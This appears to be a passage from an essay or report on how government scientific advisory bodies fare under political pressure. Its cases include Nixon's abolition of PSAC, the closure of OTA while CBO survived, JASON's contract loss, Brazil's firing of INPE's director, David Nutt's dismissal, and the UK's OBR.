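Every year one of the committee's panels told the president, in a top secret memo, that an enemy could defeat the army's latest missile defence system with decoys, other countermeasures or sheer numbers. Eisenhower and Kennedy accepted this advice. In March 1969 Richard Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had also signed the 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb, told him that a system called Safeguard "can't really do the job". Three days later Nixon announced Safeguard, to protect American missile silos and give the population some cover against a small attack.

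Nixon's staff believed the scientists' warnings about the Safeguard missile defence system. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, found a memo in the Nixon archives in which Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, listed severe limits on what the system could do. The army estimated that its first phase would save only 20 missiles from an all-out Soviet attack, and Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, warned that its military contribution would be very slight. Nixon and Kissinger still wanted it because they were determined to match Soviet programmes and not to give up a weapon unilaterally. Crawford and Sobel's model does not include this kind of failure, in which the White House receives and believes the advice but the president decides on other grounds.

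Trouble began when Congress heard the same message. All four former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard, and several members of the committee testified against it. Before testifying, members had asked DuBridge whether they should resign. He consulted Nixon and told them they should not, because Congress ought to have their personal views. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50, and the vice president's casting vote saved Safeguard.

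Kissinger wrote on an aide's memo, "We must get PSAC [the President's Science Advisory Committee] out of strategy." He also sent a colleague a list of scientists who would probably favour the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM".

### The Garwin report

The second quarrel was over a supersonic airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *The Supersonic Transport* that Kennedy had asked for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds, but by 1969 the design weighed 750,000. Its sonic boom would have been stronger than a boom that Kennedy's proposal had compared to thunder at close range.

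When Nixon took office, he ordered two reviews, one run by officials and the other by a panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, a member of PSAC. Garwin was a physicist at IBM who, as he recounts in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* (2022), had in 1951 designed the experiment that would prove the hydrogen bomb. He would have been hard to dismiss as an amateur or a pacifist.

The officials' panels reported unfavourably on the aircraft, and Garwin's panel recommended cancelling the contracts. In September 1969 Nixon announced that he would continue the programme because he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport. The White House kept Garwin's report secret until long after the dispute ended.

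In March 1969 DuBridge wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he changed sides, telling a senator that the advisers had written from "restricted points of view" and that the president, who saw the whole problem, had made a sound decision. When a congressman asked about this, he replied, "I am a soldier." In Jasanoff's terms, DuBridge had redrawn the boundary between science and politics by turning an expert's finding into one of many considerations for the president to weigh.

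Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He told them that whenever Boeing failed to meet its specifications, the aviation agency issued easier ones, and that the aircraft would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress. The House had approved the money 176 to 172 earlier in 1970, but the Senate rejected it 52 to 41 that December, and Congress ended the project the following spring. Garwin was only one of many opponents. Primack and von Hippel give more credit to William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned in his spare time using only public information, and they think Congress acted mainly because it had better uses for the money.

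### The adviser's dilemma

An adviser who sees officials mislead the public about a technical question can either stay silent, which helps the officials mislead, or speak out and risk losing access. *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974), another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, takes seriously the argument for silence, which is that an outspoken adviser may be replaced by a "yes man", and the public may lose more from that than it gained from one disclosure.

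Primack and von Hippel think that advisers stay silent too often. Some advisers compare themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality, but Primack and von Hippel reply that a science adviser's first duty is to the country. They also suspect that advisers overestimate the influence their silence will preserve. Even advisers who see how hard it is to change anything in a current dispute have high hopes for the next one. A secret 1966 study argued that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective. The generals largely ignored the criticism but took up part of a related proposal for an electronic barrier. One of the study's leaders later told Primack and von Hippel, "I was a dupe." Primack and von Hippel propose that advisers speak out when officials suppress or misrepresent information that a public debate needs.

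Eugene Skolnikoff and Harvey Brooks, who had both worked with the President's Science Advisory Committee, replied in *Science* in 1975 that a president who fears disclosure will not consult his advisers until he has mostly made up his mind. If so, advisers who go public may win that dispute, but their successors may be consulted too late to prevent the next one.

Nixon's advisers tried both loyalty and dissent. DuBridge defended the supersonic airliner, but Nixon replaced him within months. His successor, Edward David, campaigned for it and kept Garwin's report secret, but Nixon later abolished his office. Garwin testified against the airliner and stayed on the committee until early 1973, when both his term and the committee ended. Loyalty did not protect DuBridge or David, and Garwin's dissent seems to have hurt the committee more than it hurt him.

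### Why Nixon abolished the committee

In the autumn of 1972, after Nixon's re-election, the President's Science Advisory Committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with him. Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the members on their way out. "We've been fired," one of them told him, as Stever (2002) recalls in *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the Office of Science and Technology, the White House staff that supported the committee. Stever took over some of the science adviser's work, and the National Security Council and the Pentagon took over defence questions.

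The usual explanation is that Nixon abolished the committee to punish public dissent. Garwin thinks that the testimony on missiles probably contributed and that his report on the airliner may have. Stever thinks blaming missile defence alone is too simple, and he points to the rival White House staffs that had taken over the committee's subjects. Even Killian, who wanted a new science council, conceded in 1975 that the National Security Council now had its own technical panels, which appeared to work well. The reorganisation also eliminated the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which was known for publicly defying Nixon.

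Duplication alone does not explain the hostility, though. When Stever said that the government still needed something like PSAC, two of Nixon's senior officials told him this was "not in the cards", and he remembers that the White House hated even the committee's name. The two explanations work best together. Kissinger's staff wrote memos about Safeguard nearly as sceptical as the committee's, but they wrote them for Kissinger, not the Senate. Once the White House could hear the same doubts from people it controlled, it had little to lose by closing the committee.

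Nixon had to share his advisers with Congress, and the more eminent they were, the more damage they could do to him there. This gave him a motive to dismiss them that is absent from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the adviser has only one listener. In Di Tella and Rotemberg's model, voters fear competent leaders for a similar reason.

Being established in law did not help either. Kennedy had given the Office of Science and Technology a legal basis, and a 1958 statute had created the space council. But Congress had allowed presidents to reorganise the executive branch unless it objected within 60 days, and it did not object. One congressman told Stever, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants." Carpenter's theory would have predicted this, since the committee had many admirers among scientists but few among the politicians who could have saved it.

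Events soon supported the committee's position on missile defence. Safeguard became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. In 1976 Ford signed a law restoring a White House science office, but he did not bring back PSAC. Skolnikoff and Brooks had argued that a law creating an office cannot make a president confide in it. They warned that a body near the president with political power of its own "almost certainly will be ignored and probably will be destroyed".

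### Whether this was populism

Oppenheimer's accusers were senior officials, a former congressional aide and fellow physicists, who argued in a closed hearing about whether he was a security risk. They did not claim to speak for the people against an elite. McCarthy attacked privileged people as traitors, and his campaign made it dangerous for officials to look lenient, but he did not bring this case.

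The language around Nixon came a little closer to populism. Whitehead (1974), a White House memo written two weeks after Nixon resigned, complains of an "academic physicist-dominated science establishment". But the people it suggested Ford meet instead included executives of IBM, Texas Instruments and General Electric as well as university scientists, so Whitehead wanted a broader elite rather than the judgment of ordinary people. Senator Barry Goldwater accused the supersonic airliner's scientific critics of scare tactics and compared them with the opponents of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He attacked their honesty but did not say that the public should decide technical questions such as how loud a sonic boom was.

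Members of the public who joined these disputes mostly took the scientists' side. People who lived nearby protested against the proposed missile sites. Shurcliff's league against the sonic boom had about 4,000 members, who paid for most of the campaign against the American airliner. A populist could easily have adopted that cause, since it set taxpayers and people under the flight path against Boeing and the White House.

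Both were disputes over loyalty, to the state in Oppenheimer's case and to a president in PSAC's, so neither should be called populist. A populist leader would have Nixon's motive for removing a credible witness, and would also have supporters ready to believe that the witness was corrupt.

### How much two cases can prove

A well-documented case can establish what people knew and when. The Nixon archives make it very unlikely that PSAC lost its place because the White House thought its science was poor. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that technical credibility always protects an adviser.

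Two cases cannot establish how often such advisers lose their place, because nobody has counted the committees that contradicted a president in private and carried on as before. The best-known histories also concentrate on fights. Primack and von Hippel say in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that they chose issues that had erupted into national debates. They found that scientists' public activities had influenced the outcomes much more than confidential advice had. But when confidential advice works, there is often no national debate to study. In 1969, for example, Kissinger asked PSAC for a panel on chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon then renounced biological weapons, which went further than the panel had expected. Garwin, who served on the panel, says its work was a small part of what was going on at the time. Still, the White House asked for PSAC's help with these weapons in the same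 year that it resented the committee's views on another weapon.

The two committees also differed in too many ways for a comparison to explain why only one survived. The General Advisory Committee was established by statute, served an agency, and had given its most controversial advice in secret. PSAC served the president directly, and its members contradicted him in front of Congress. Any of these differences might have been decisive. Finding out which mattered requires comparing bodies that were more alike, or at least including one that did not answer to the president, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created for itself in 1972 and closed in 1995.

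## Advisory bodies of similar technical standing that met different fates

In October 1972, three months before Nixon abolished PSAC, Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which no president could close. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but kept the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a slightly younger agency that estimates what proposed laws would cost. Both had expert staff and a reputation for careful work, so expertise alone cannot explain why only CBO still exists.

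JASON, a group of independent scientists, and the State Department's arms control board also had similar technical standing but met different fates. The Pentagon dropped JASON in 2019, and another agency took it on within weeks. The arms control board lost all its members in 2001, while Richard Garwin was its chairman. Garwin's testimony had earlier helped turn Nixon against the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

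### Two offices that served Congress

Congress wanted scientists of its own because the executive branch had so many. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. He wanted more expertise under the control of elected members, even though his complaint sounds populist.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA had a budget of $21.3 million in its last full year and could employ up to 143 people, as well as many contractors. It produced about 750 reports and papers over its lifetime, roughly 35 a year. Only committee chairs, OTA's director and its governing board could start a study. The board had six voting members from each party. OTA's reports set out options without recommending any.

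OTA was less cautious at first. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes how its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to choose its own subjects and lead national policy on technology. He lasted less than a year, and Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) describes how his successor, John Gibbons, kept OTA out of controversy and put it at the service of Congress. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties thought OTA highly credible.

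In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber traces this neutrality to the structure of Congress. An adviser who serves one president can prosper by taking that president's side. OTA served many committees and both parties, so if it took sides, those it opposed might turn against it. Its neutrality earned wide respect, but Bimber argues that it also left OTA without determined defenders.

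Some Republicans never accepted that OTA was neutral. In 1984 it published a study in which the physicist Ashton Carter was sceptical of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Experts from Los Alamos and the missile defence programme questioned the study's accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence as well. Further expert review could not settle the dispute because each side thought the other's experts had already made up their minds.

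In 1995, however, OTA's opponents mainly argued that Congress didn't need it. Republicans had just won both houses on a promise to shrink government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said that OTA had done a good job and had "good, solid professionals", but that the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditors could do the same work. Some of OTA's reports took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later said that too many had arrived after Congress had made its decisions.

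OTA had defenders, including Republicans. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting their budget to $15 million, and Henry Hyde spoke for the plan. The Senate appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the transfer never became law. Houghton and Hyde valued OTA, but neither needed it to pass immediate legislation.

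CBO was harder to do without. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 gives it a role in lawmaking, and it almost always completes a cost estimate before a bill reaches the floor. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) reports that it prepares hundreds of estimates a year and answers thousands of requests for technical help. For one recent defence bill, it analysed 2,809 amendments from 419 members, more than three quarters of Congress. The Congress that closed OTA also needed CBO for its central promise of a balanced budget. The law that ended a government shutdown in November 1995 committed Congress and President Clinton to balancing the budget by 2002, according to CBO's estimates.

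CBO makes no policy recommendations either, so neutrality alone cannot have caused OTA's closure. Bimber explains more with his other observation, that OTA's contribution to policy was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of its sister agencies. But members might have valued CBO more even without the Budget Act, because nearly every bill costs money and few depend on questions about lasers or genes.

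### The budget office under attack

Being useful has not spared CBO from political attacks. In November 2025 the House Budget Committee called a hearing to examine the accuracy of CBO's estimates, and members questioned its director, Phillip Swagel, about their accuracy and the case for an independent audit. At the same hearing, the committee's Republican chairman treated CBO as an authority, citing its work on health insurance premiums in support of his party's budget law (House Budget Committee, *Top Moments*, 2025).

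In January 2026 Representative Mills introduced a one-sentence resolution, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). Either chamber can remove the director by passing such a resolution, according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby News (2026), which lists no action on this one after it went to committee. In July a large group of House Republicans arranged to meet the director, Phillip Swagel, while drafting another party-line bill, according to Political Wire's *House Republicans to Huddle with CBO Chief* (2026).

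CBO had 274 staff in March 2026 and funding of $74.8 million for the year. Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* projected that the staff would shrink to about 268 because CBO had to spend more on security after someone broke into its emails. Swagel also told Congress that CBO had lost access to data on student borrowers' incomes, because the Education Department now gets the data from the tax authority and the law does not let CBO see them. CBO's role in congressional procedure means that Congress will keep asking for estimates, but it does not guarantee CBO the staff or data to make good ones.

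It also does not settle who runs CBO. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, listed appointments at CBO and at Congress's auditor among the issues complicating budget talks in November 2026. A majority that disliked CBO's estimates could appoint a friendlier director, with much less disruption than closing an office that Congress uses every week.

### A law without an office

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The law still provides for a director, a board and a council of outside advisers, but Congress doesn't fund them. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final budget left it out. The National Academy of Public Administration studied Congress's need for scientific advice that year and did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, explained that Congress had chosen for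 25 years not to reopen it, which made him doubt that support for a new OTA would last.

The old suspicion of bias also persisted. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* argued in 2004 that Republicans opposed reviving OTA mostly because they believed it had given liberal policies a scientific gloss. Members who cited duplication in the 1995 debate may therefore have been giving a more polite reason for closing an office they distrusted.

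Congress has since rebuilt part of OTA's work inside its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Packard had said in 1995 that GAO could already do what OTA did. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot project in technology assessment, which produced a report on biometric border controls. GAO had published 16 such assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it gathered 49 staff into a new science and technology team and planned to expand it to as many as 140.

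As of 2020, this GAO team had no statutory authority for technology assessments and worked under instructions that Congress gave in the reports accompanying spending bills. OTA had a statute but no staff. A law that only creates a body does little to protect it when the legislature that passed the law also controls the body's funding.

GAO's team will probably grow if committees come to rely on it, according to Washington Monthly (2023). Its future also depends on that of GAO, which has powerful critics. In November 2026 President Trump's nominee to lead GAO was Eric Ueland, a deputy to the White House budget director, Russell Vought. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* reports that Vought once said GAO "shouldn't exist". The nomination faced obstacles in the outgoing Senate, according to *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*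 (Heckman, 2026).

### JASON and the arms control board

JASON has advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1959, often on secret questions about weapons. For more than 50 years, the Pentagon funded it through a contract that other agencies could also use to commission studies. On March 28, 2019, two days before that contract ran out, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one and offered to pay for a single study instead. An official told the Federation of American Scientists that he did not know the reason for the decision, and the Pentagon's research office refused to discuss it.

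The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, had three studies planned with JASON at the time. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* lists their subjects as cyber security, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium. By late April the NNSA had stepped in to keep JASON going. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, welcomed the decision in *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call*. Defense Daily also reported that the NNSA awarded a $5 million contract in June and extended it the following January.

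Members of Congress came to JASON's defence slightly later. On May 3, members of both parties and both chambers wrote to the Pentagon that dropping JASON could damage national security (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). That December, Congress passed a defence law directing the Pentagon to reach a new arrangement with the group. The dates suggest that a client with unfinished work kept JASON going in the spring, and that Congress then helped it get a more lasting arrangement.

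JASON was still at work in March 2026, when it completed a congressionally ordered study of the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, reports that JASON concluded the changes seen so far do not call the weapons' present performance into question. JASON still encouraged the nuclear agency to develop the capacity to make new cores, but its finding weakens the case for making them urgently. The agency plans to produce 80 a year, partly at a new plant provisionally estimated to cost $25 billion.

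The agency that rescued JASON in 2019 therefore had reason to dislike this study. It released an unclassified summary in August and withheld the full report. It had also tried to withhold the summary, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). The Union opposes the new cores, so it is not a neutral source. Even so, the episode shows that although having several sponsors makes it easier for a body to survive, each sponsor can still keep unwelcome findings from the public.

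The State Department was the only sponsor of its Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board, which advised it on technical matters. The board's members included specialists in biological and chemical weapons. Garwin belonged to both the board and JASON, so the two bodies shared some expertise. He said that the George W. Bush administration dismissed the entire board after taking office, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001) recounts.

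John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Garwin that there would be a new committee. The department did not appoint one until 2005, when Fred Thompson, a former Republican senator, became chairman. It soon renamed the board the International Security Advisory Board. The board survived, but the scientists who had served on it in 2001 lost their seats. The published accounts rely largely on Garwin's account and do not give the administration's reasons. It may simply have wanted to choose its own advisers.

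The Bush administration's treatment of another panel is better documented. When Congress established the nuclear agency in 2000, it also created an independent committee of technical experts to advise the agency. Some of the committee's physicists had published articles explaining that nuclear "bunker busters", which the administration wanted money to research, could do little against deeply buried targets and would spread a lot of fallout. WebExhibits' *Dismissal of Nuclear Weapons & Arms Control Panels* reports that a senior official complained to the physicists about the articles and that the agency abolished the committee in June 2003. The agency's head said there was "no shortage of advice", since the weapons laboratories employed many physicists. Packard had used a similar argument against OTA. In 2019 the agency decided that it needed outside physicists and took over JASON's contract.

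### Testing four possible protections

These histories suggest four things that might protect an advisory body: a routine task that others depend on, several sponsors, a legal role in a procedure, and low visibility. If one of them protects advisers in general, it should help explain the different fates in both pairs.

| Body | Routine task | Several sponsors | Legal role in a procedure | Low visibility | What happened |
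|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Yes | No | Yes | No | Still operating |
| OTA | No | No | No | Partly | No funding since 1996 |
| JASON | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Lost its main contract but found another |
| Arms control board | None evident | No | No | Yes | New members after about four years |

Having a routine task clearly distinguishes CBO from OTA, but it explains JASON's survival less well. The nuclear agency wanted JASON's three studies, but JASON works on separate projects, most of which an agency could postpone without much trouble. Its case suggests that a body can survive without a routine task as long as a funder wants its next project.

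Having several sponsors probably saved JASON, while the arms control board had only one. But Congress paid for both OTA and CBO, so the number of sponsors cannot explain why it kept CBO and closed OTA. OTA's history does show that a body can have many users without having many sponsors. Many committees used its reports but did not pay for them from their own budgets, and Congress could close it with a single spending bill.

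A legal role in a procedure is the most promising of the four, judging by the first pair. Laws also created OTA and the nuclear agency's committee, but officials could act without waiting for their advice. CBO's estimates are part of the process by which a bill reaches a vote. It is hard to say how much the law itself protects CBO, because the Budget Act also gave CBO its routine work. Congress could change the Act if it found the estimates useless. JASON survived in 2019 without a legal role of this kind, so such a role cannot be essential.

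Low visibility offers the least protection. CBO is often in the news and has outlasted OTA by three decades, while obscurity did not save the members of the arms control board. Obscurity may keep a body from becoming a target, but few people will notice or object if an official dismisses it. JASON had worked quietly for 60 years, but when it got into trouble, a story in *Science* magazine and a letter from Congress helped it. This fits Carpenter's theory that a good reputation among the right audiences protects a body. JASON needed a few members of Congress and one agency to know its work, and most voters had probably never heard of it.

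The duplication argument suggests that being hard to replace may also protect an advisory body. Opponents of OTA pointed to other agencies that could do its work, and the nuclear agency pointed to its laboratories. Congress could also have relied on the White House's budget office for cost estimates, but then it would have depended on the president's figures. What counts as a replacement is partly a matter of opinion, however. Packard had said that GAO already had the capacity, but GAO needed years to build it.

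With four bodies and five possible protections, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. The pairs are also imperfect matches. OTA employed mostly scientists and CBO mostly economists, and the arms control board and JASON lost their sponsors 18 years apart, under different presidents. Nobody has explained why the Pentagon dropped JASON, so the group may have survived either a political attack or a bureaucratic decision. The pairs are interesting because their fates differed, so they are a poor guide to how often any of these protections works.

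Populism played little visible part in any of these cases. Packard wanted to save money, and Bolton told Garwin that the government would appoint new experts. Neither said that ordinary people should decide technical questions. A populist government might care less about losing CBO's estimates or JASON's studies if its supporters saw both as products of a corrupt elite. Protections that depend on a government's need for expert work would then be weaker.

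## Expert advice under political attack outside the United States

Jair Bolsonaro won Brazil's presidency in 2018 running as an outsider against a corrupt establishment. Seven months after taking office, he removed the head of a government science institute over the institute's figures. Populism is easier to see in this dispute than in the closing of PSAC or OTA. In Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, people attacked experts for a wider mix of reasons, not all of them populist.

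### Brazil's deforestation figures

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has used satellites to track deforestation in the Amazon since 1988. Mongabay's *Future of Amazon deforestation data in doubt as research head sacked* (2019) describes its monitoring as among the best in the tropics and uncontroversial until Bolsonaro's presidency. INPE publishes an annual total and issues rapid alerts that help inspectors catch illegal clearing. In June 2019, INPE detected 88 percent more deforestation than in June 2018.

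Bolsonaro called the data "a lie" and accused INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, of serving "some NGO", according to Scientific American's *Brazil's Sacked Space Director Speaks Out on Attacks on Science*. Galvão publicly defended the institute. On August 2 the science ministry confirmed that it had fired him, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT-Trained Physicist Fired in Brazil Amid Spat Over Amazon Data* (2019).

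The government also made a technical case against the figures. Monthly alerts can mislead because clouds may hide a clearing one month and reveal it the next. The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, tried to explain away the June increase, but *As Amazon deforestation in Brazil rises, Bolsonaro administration attacks the messenger* (Fearnside, 2019) found his criticism flawed. INPE's July data confirmed the rising trend, according to Earthsight's *Ricardo Galvão* (2019). That November, INPE's annual survey put the year's loss at almost 9,800 square kilometres, about 30 percent more than the year before. Bolsonaro did not reinstate Galvão even though he had been right.

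INPE's staff feared for the monitoring programme, but it continued. Physics World's *Outrage as Brazil's president casts doubt on Amazon deforestation rate* (2019) reports that the provisional director was an air force officer with a master's degree in remote sensing from INPE itself. Falsifying the data would also have been risky, because other groups track the forest with their own satellite images. In Kartik's terms, outsiders could check the evidence, which made it hard to suppress.

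Brazil's space research institute, INPE, survived and kept measuring deforestation honestly, but it had little influence on President Bolsonaro and could not make him act on its findings. Annual forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2021. The government released that figure only after the UN climate summit in Glasgow, although INPE's report was dated before the summit began.

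In January 2023 the new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, brought Galvão back into public office as head of the federal agency that funds research. Deforestation fell to about 6,300 square kilometres in the year to July 2024. INPE's technical standing had hardly changed since 2019, so the difference was mainly due to the new president's aims for the forest.

Bolsonaro's accusation was populist because he portrayed a scientist as the agent of a hidden and self-interested elite. He did not go as far as science-related populism, because he never proposed that ordinary Brazilians should decide how much forest had been lost. Galvão replied, as quoted in Eos, that in scientific matters "there is no authority above the sovereignty of science". Most scientists would agree, but a populist could take this as an admission that experts want to rule.

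### A minister loses patience

David Nutt, a neuroscientist, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs until October 2009, when the interior minister, Alan Johnson, dismissed him. Earlier that year Nutt had apologised for comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. In a July lecture, which he had discussed with the interior ministry beforehand, he criticised the way government policy separated alcohol and tobacco from illegal drugs. Johnson dismissed him after an edited version of the lecture became public. Corbyn (2009), in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, quotes Johnson as saying that he respected Nutt's views but that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

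Johnson complained that Nutt had contradicted him in public, much as Nixon had complained about members of PSAC. Johnson did not accuse Nutt of corruption or claim that the public knew better. The opposition Conservatives said he should have sacked Nutt sooner, so a change of government would probably not have saved Nutt's job.

Other scientists protested. Two council members resigned within two days and three more after a meeting with Johnson on November 10, according to The Independent's *Drug ban chaos after resignation of adviser*. The protests did not get Nutt his job back, but the government agreed to write down rules for handling scientific advice. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), outside advisers may publish their research, speak to the media and make their advice public even when it conflicts with policy. Ministers should not reject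 advice before its publication, and should normally meet a committee's chair before deciding against it.

Under the principles, the government and its advisers also "should not act to undermine mutual trust". Corbyn (2010), in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, reports that more than 40 eminent scientists had asked the government to remove this clause because they considered it subjective. The science minister replied that anyone dismissing an adviser would have to identify a clear breach. But a minister in Johnson's position could call Nutt's lecture a clear breach.

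Within a week, the council had to decide what to recommend about mephedrone, a new party drug that newspapers had linked to several deaths. It recommended a ban, and Johnson announced one the same day. Most members had first seen the final report only hours earlier, according to Chemistry World's *Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory*. Eric Carlin, who resigned over the decision, wrote that the council had hurried so that its chairman could leave to brief Johnson before press announcements. If Carlin was right, the minister influenced the council's decision even though he formally followed its advice.

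The resignations also left the council without several of its chemists and pharmacologists, so it relied on outside consultants for some of its work on mephedrone. The law had required the minister to appoint at least one person with experience in each of six fields, including medicine, pharmacy and chemistry, until the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* removed that requirement. Ministers could then fill vacancies more easily, but the law no longer guaranteed that the council would include a chemist.

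After the 2010 election, the new UK government added a reference to the principles to the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers. Under the code, ministers should consider the principles, but it is not a law, and a dismissed adviser cannot use it to get their seat back.

### A budget without a forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes Britain's official forecasts of the economy and the public finances. A Conservative-led government created it in 2010 because people suspected the Treasury of adjusting its own forecasts to suit ministers. Like the Congressional Budget Office in Washington, it has a legal role in a procedure, but the government bypassed that role in 2022.

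On September 23 of that year, Liz Truss's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. Within days, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy government bonds. Truss sacked Kwarteng three weeks after the announcement and resigned less than a week later.

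Nation.Cymru's *Nigel Farage may scrap OBR if Reform wins next general election* (2026) reports a common view that the missing forecast contributed to investors' reaction against Truss, but how much it contributed is unclear. Investors were also reacting to the tax cuts themselves, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made the fall in prices worse. An honest forecast might also have alarmed investors by showing how much the government would need to borrow.

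Kwarteng later told students that the OBR was "probably too powerful" and limited radical policies. Rentoul, in *Scrapping the OBR could be Nigel Farage's Liz Truss moment*, reports that Ed Balls, a former Labour minister, replied that Kwarteng had cut the OBR out and was still constrained. The constraint was the need to borrow from people who doubted his plans. Carpenter's theory fits this case well, because the OBR has a strong reputation with lenders and a British government cannot do without them. Brazil's space institute also had admirers abroad, but Bolsonaro could manage without their approval.

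Parliament closed the gap in 2024. The Treasury must now request an OBR report before a minister announces measures that cost at least 1 percent of GDP in any year, or roughly £30 billion (Full Fact, *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out*). If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must assess the measures anyway (UK Parliament, explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility Bill*, 2024). Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt (Tax Journal, *Budget Responsibility Bill enacted*). The government can still go ahead with the measures if the forecast is damning.

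The law does not protect the OBR from a party that wants to abolish it. In January 2026 Nigel Farage, leader of the populist party Reform UK, said he was seriously considering doing so. He called the OBR a "Blairite-style quango", meaning an unelected public body in the style of Tony Blair's governments, and said it was "dictating policy to elected politicians". He objected that power had moved away from the elected government. This closely resembles Mudde's account of why populists dislike institutions that stand above the popular will.

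Six weeks later, Reform's new economic spokesman, Robert Jenrick, promised to keep the OBR. The Independent's *Reform UK to overhaul OBR if it gets into power* quotes him as saying the party was "happy to have our homework marked". Reform evidently wanted to look responsible with money, which Rentoul identified as its weak point with voters. Jenrick still wanted to break up what he called a "cosy consensus" at the OBR, hire forecasters through competitions, and pay those whose predictions proved most accurate. Paying for accuracy might appeal to a critic with purely technical concerns, but Jenrick also said the OBR had overestimated the benefits of low-skilled migration, so his reforms could serve his party's policy as well.

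Some on the left made a complaint similar to Reform's. *Don't abolish the OBR* (Eaton, 2026) quotes the Labour politician Louise Haigh attacking "unelected institutions" that limit what a government can attempt, and notes that trade unions called the OBR a "straitjacket". Eaton replies that the chancellor chose the fiscal rules herself and could change them. He adds that Viktor Orbán scrapped Hungary's fiscal watchdog soon after taking power, so a populist government can carry out a threat like Farage's.

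The OBR made a serious mistake in November 2025, when outsiders got hold of its budget forecast before the chancellor's speech. Its chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned, and Parliament's Treasury Committee then opened an inquiry (Treasury Committee, *The Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026). The committee, whose members came from three parties, rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence (Treasury Committee, *Don't shoot the messenger*, 2026). It also has the final say on who becomes chair (Civil Service World, *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair*, 2026). Nutt had no such protection, since a minister could dismiss him without anyone else's approval.

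### Dutch farmers and the nitrogen model

When Dutch farmers disputed official figures on nitrogen pollution, their government appointed outsiders to check the methods.

Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on heaths and bogs, where it helps grasses crowd out rarer plants. European law requires the Netherlands to protect many of these places. In May 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the government's scheme for permitting new sources of nitrogen, and thousands of farm and building projects stalled. The public health institute, RIVM, calculated that almost half of the nitrogen came from Dutch farms. That October, farmers drove tractors to The Hague and to RIVM's headquarters. They complained that the institute relied on a computer model and took too few measurements.

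A committee under the environmental scientist Leen Hordijk reported in 2020 that RIVM's methods were sound for estimating nitrogen across the country, but that its model was not suitable for the very local calculations officials used when granting permits. The committee recommended more measurements. Its findings supported both RIVM's national figures and the doubts of farmers whose permits depended on a calculation for one patch of heath.

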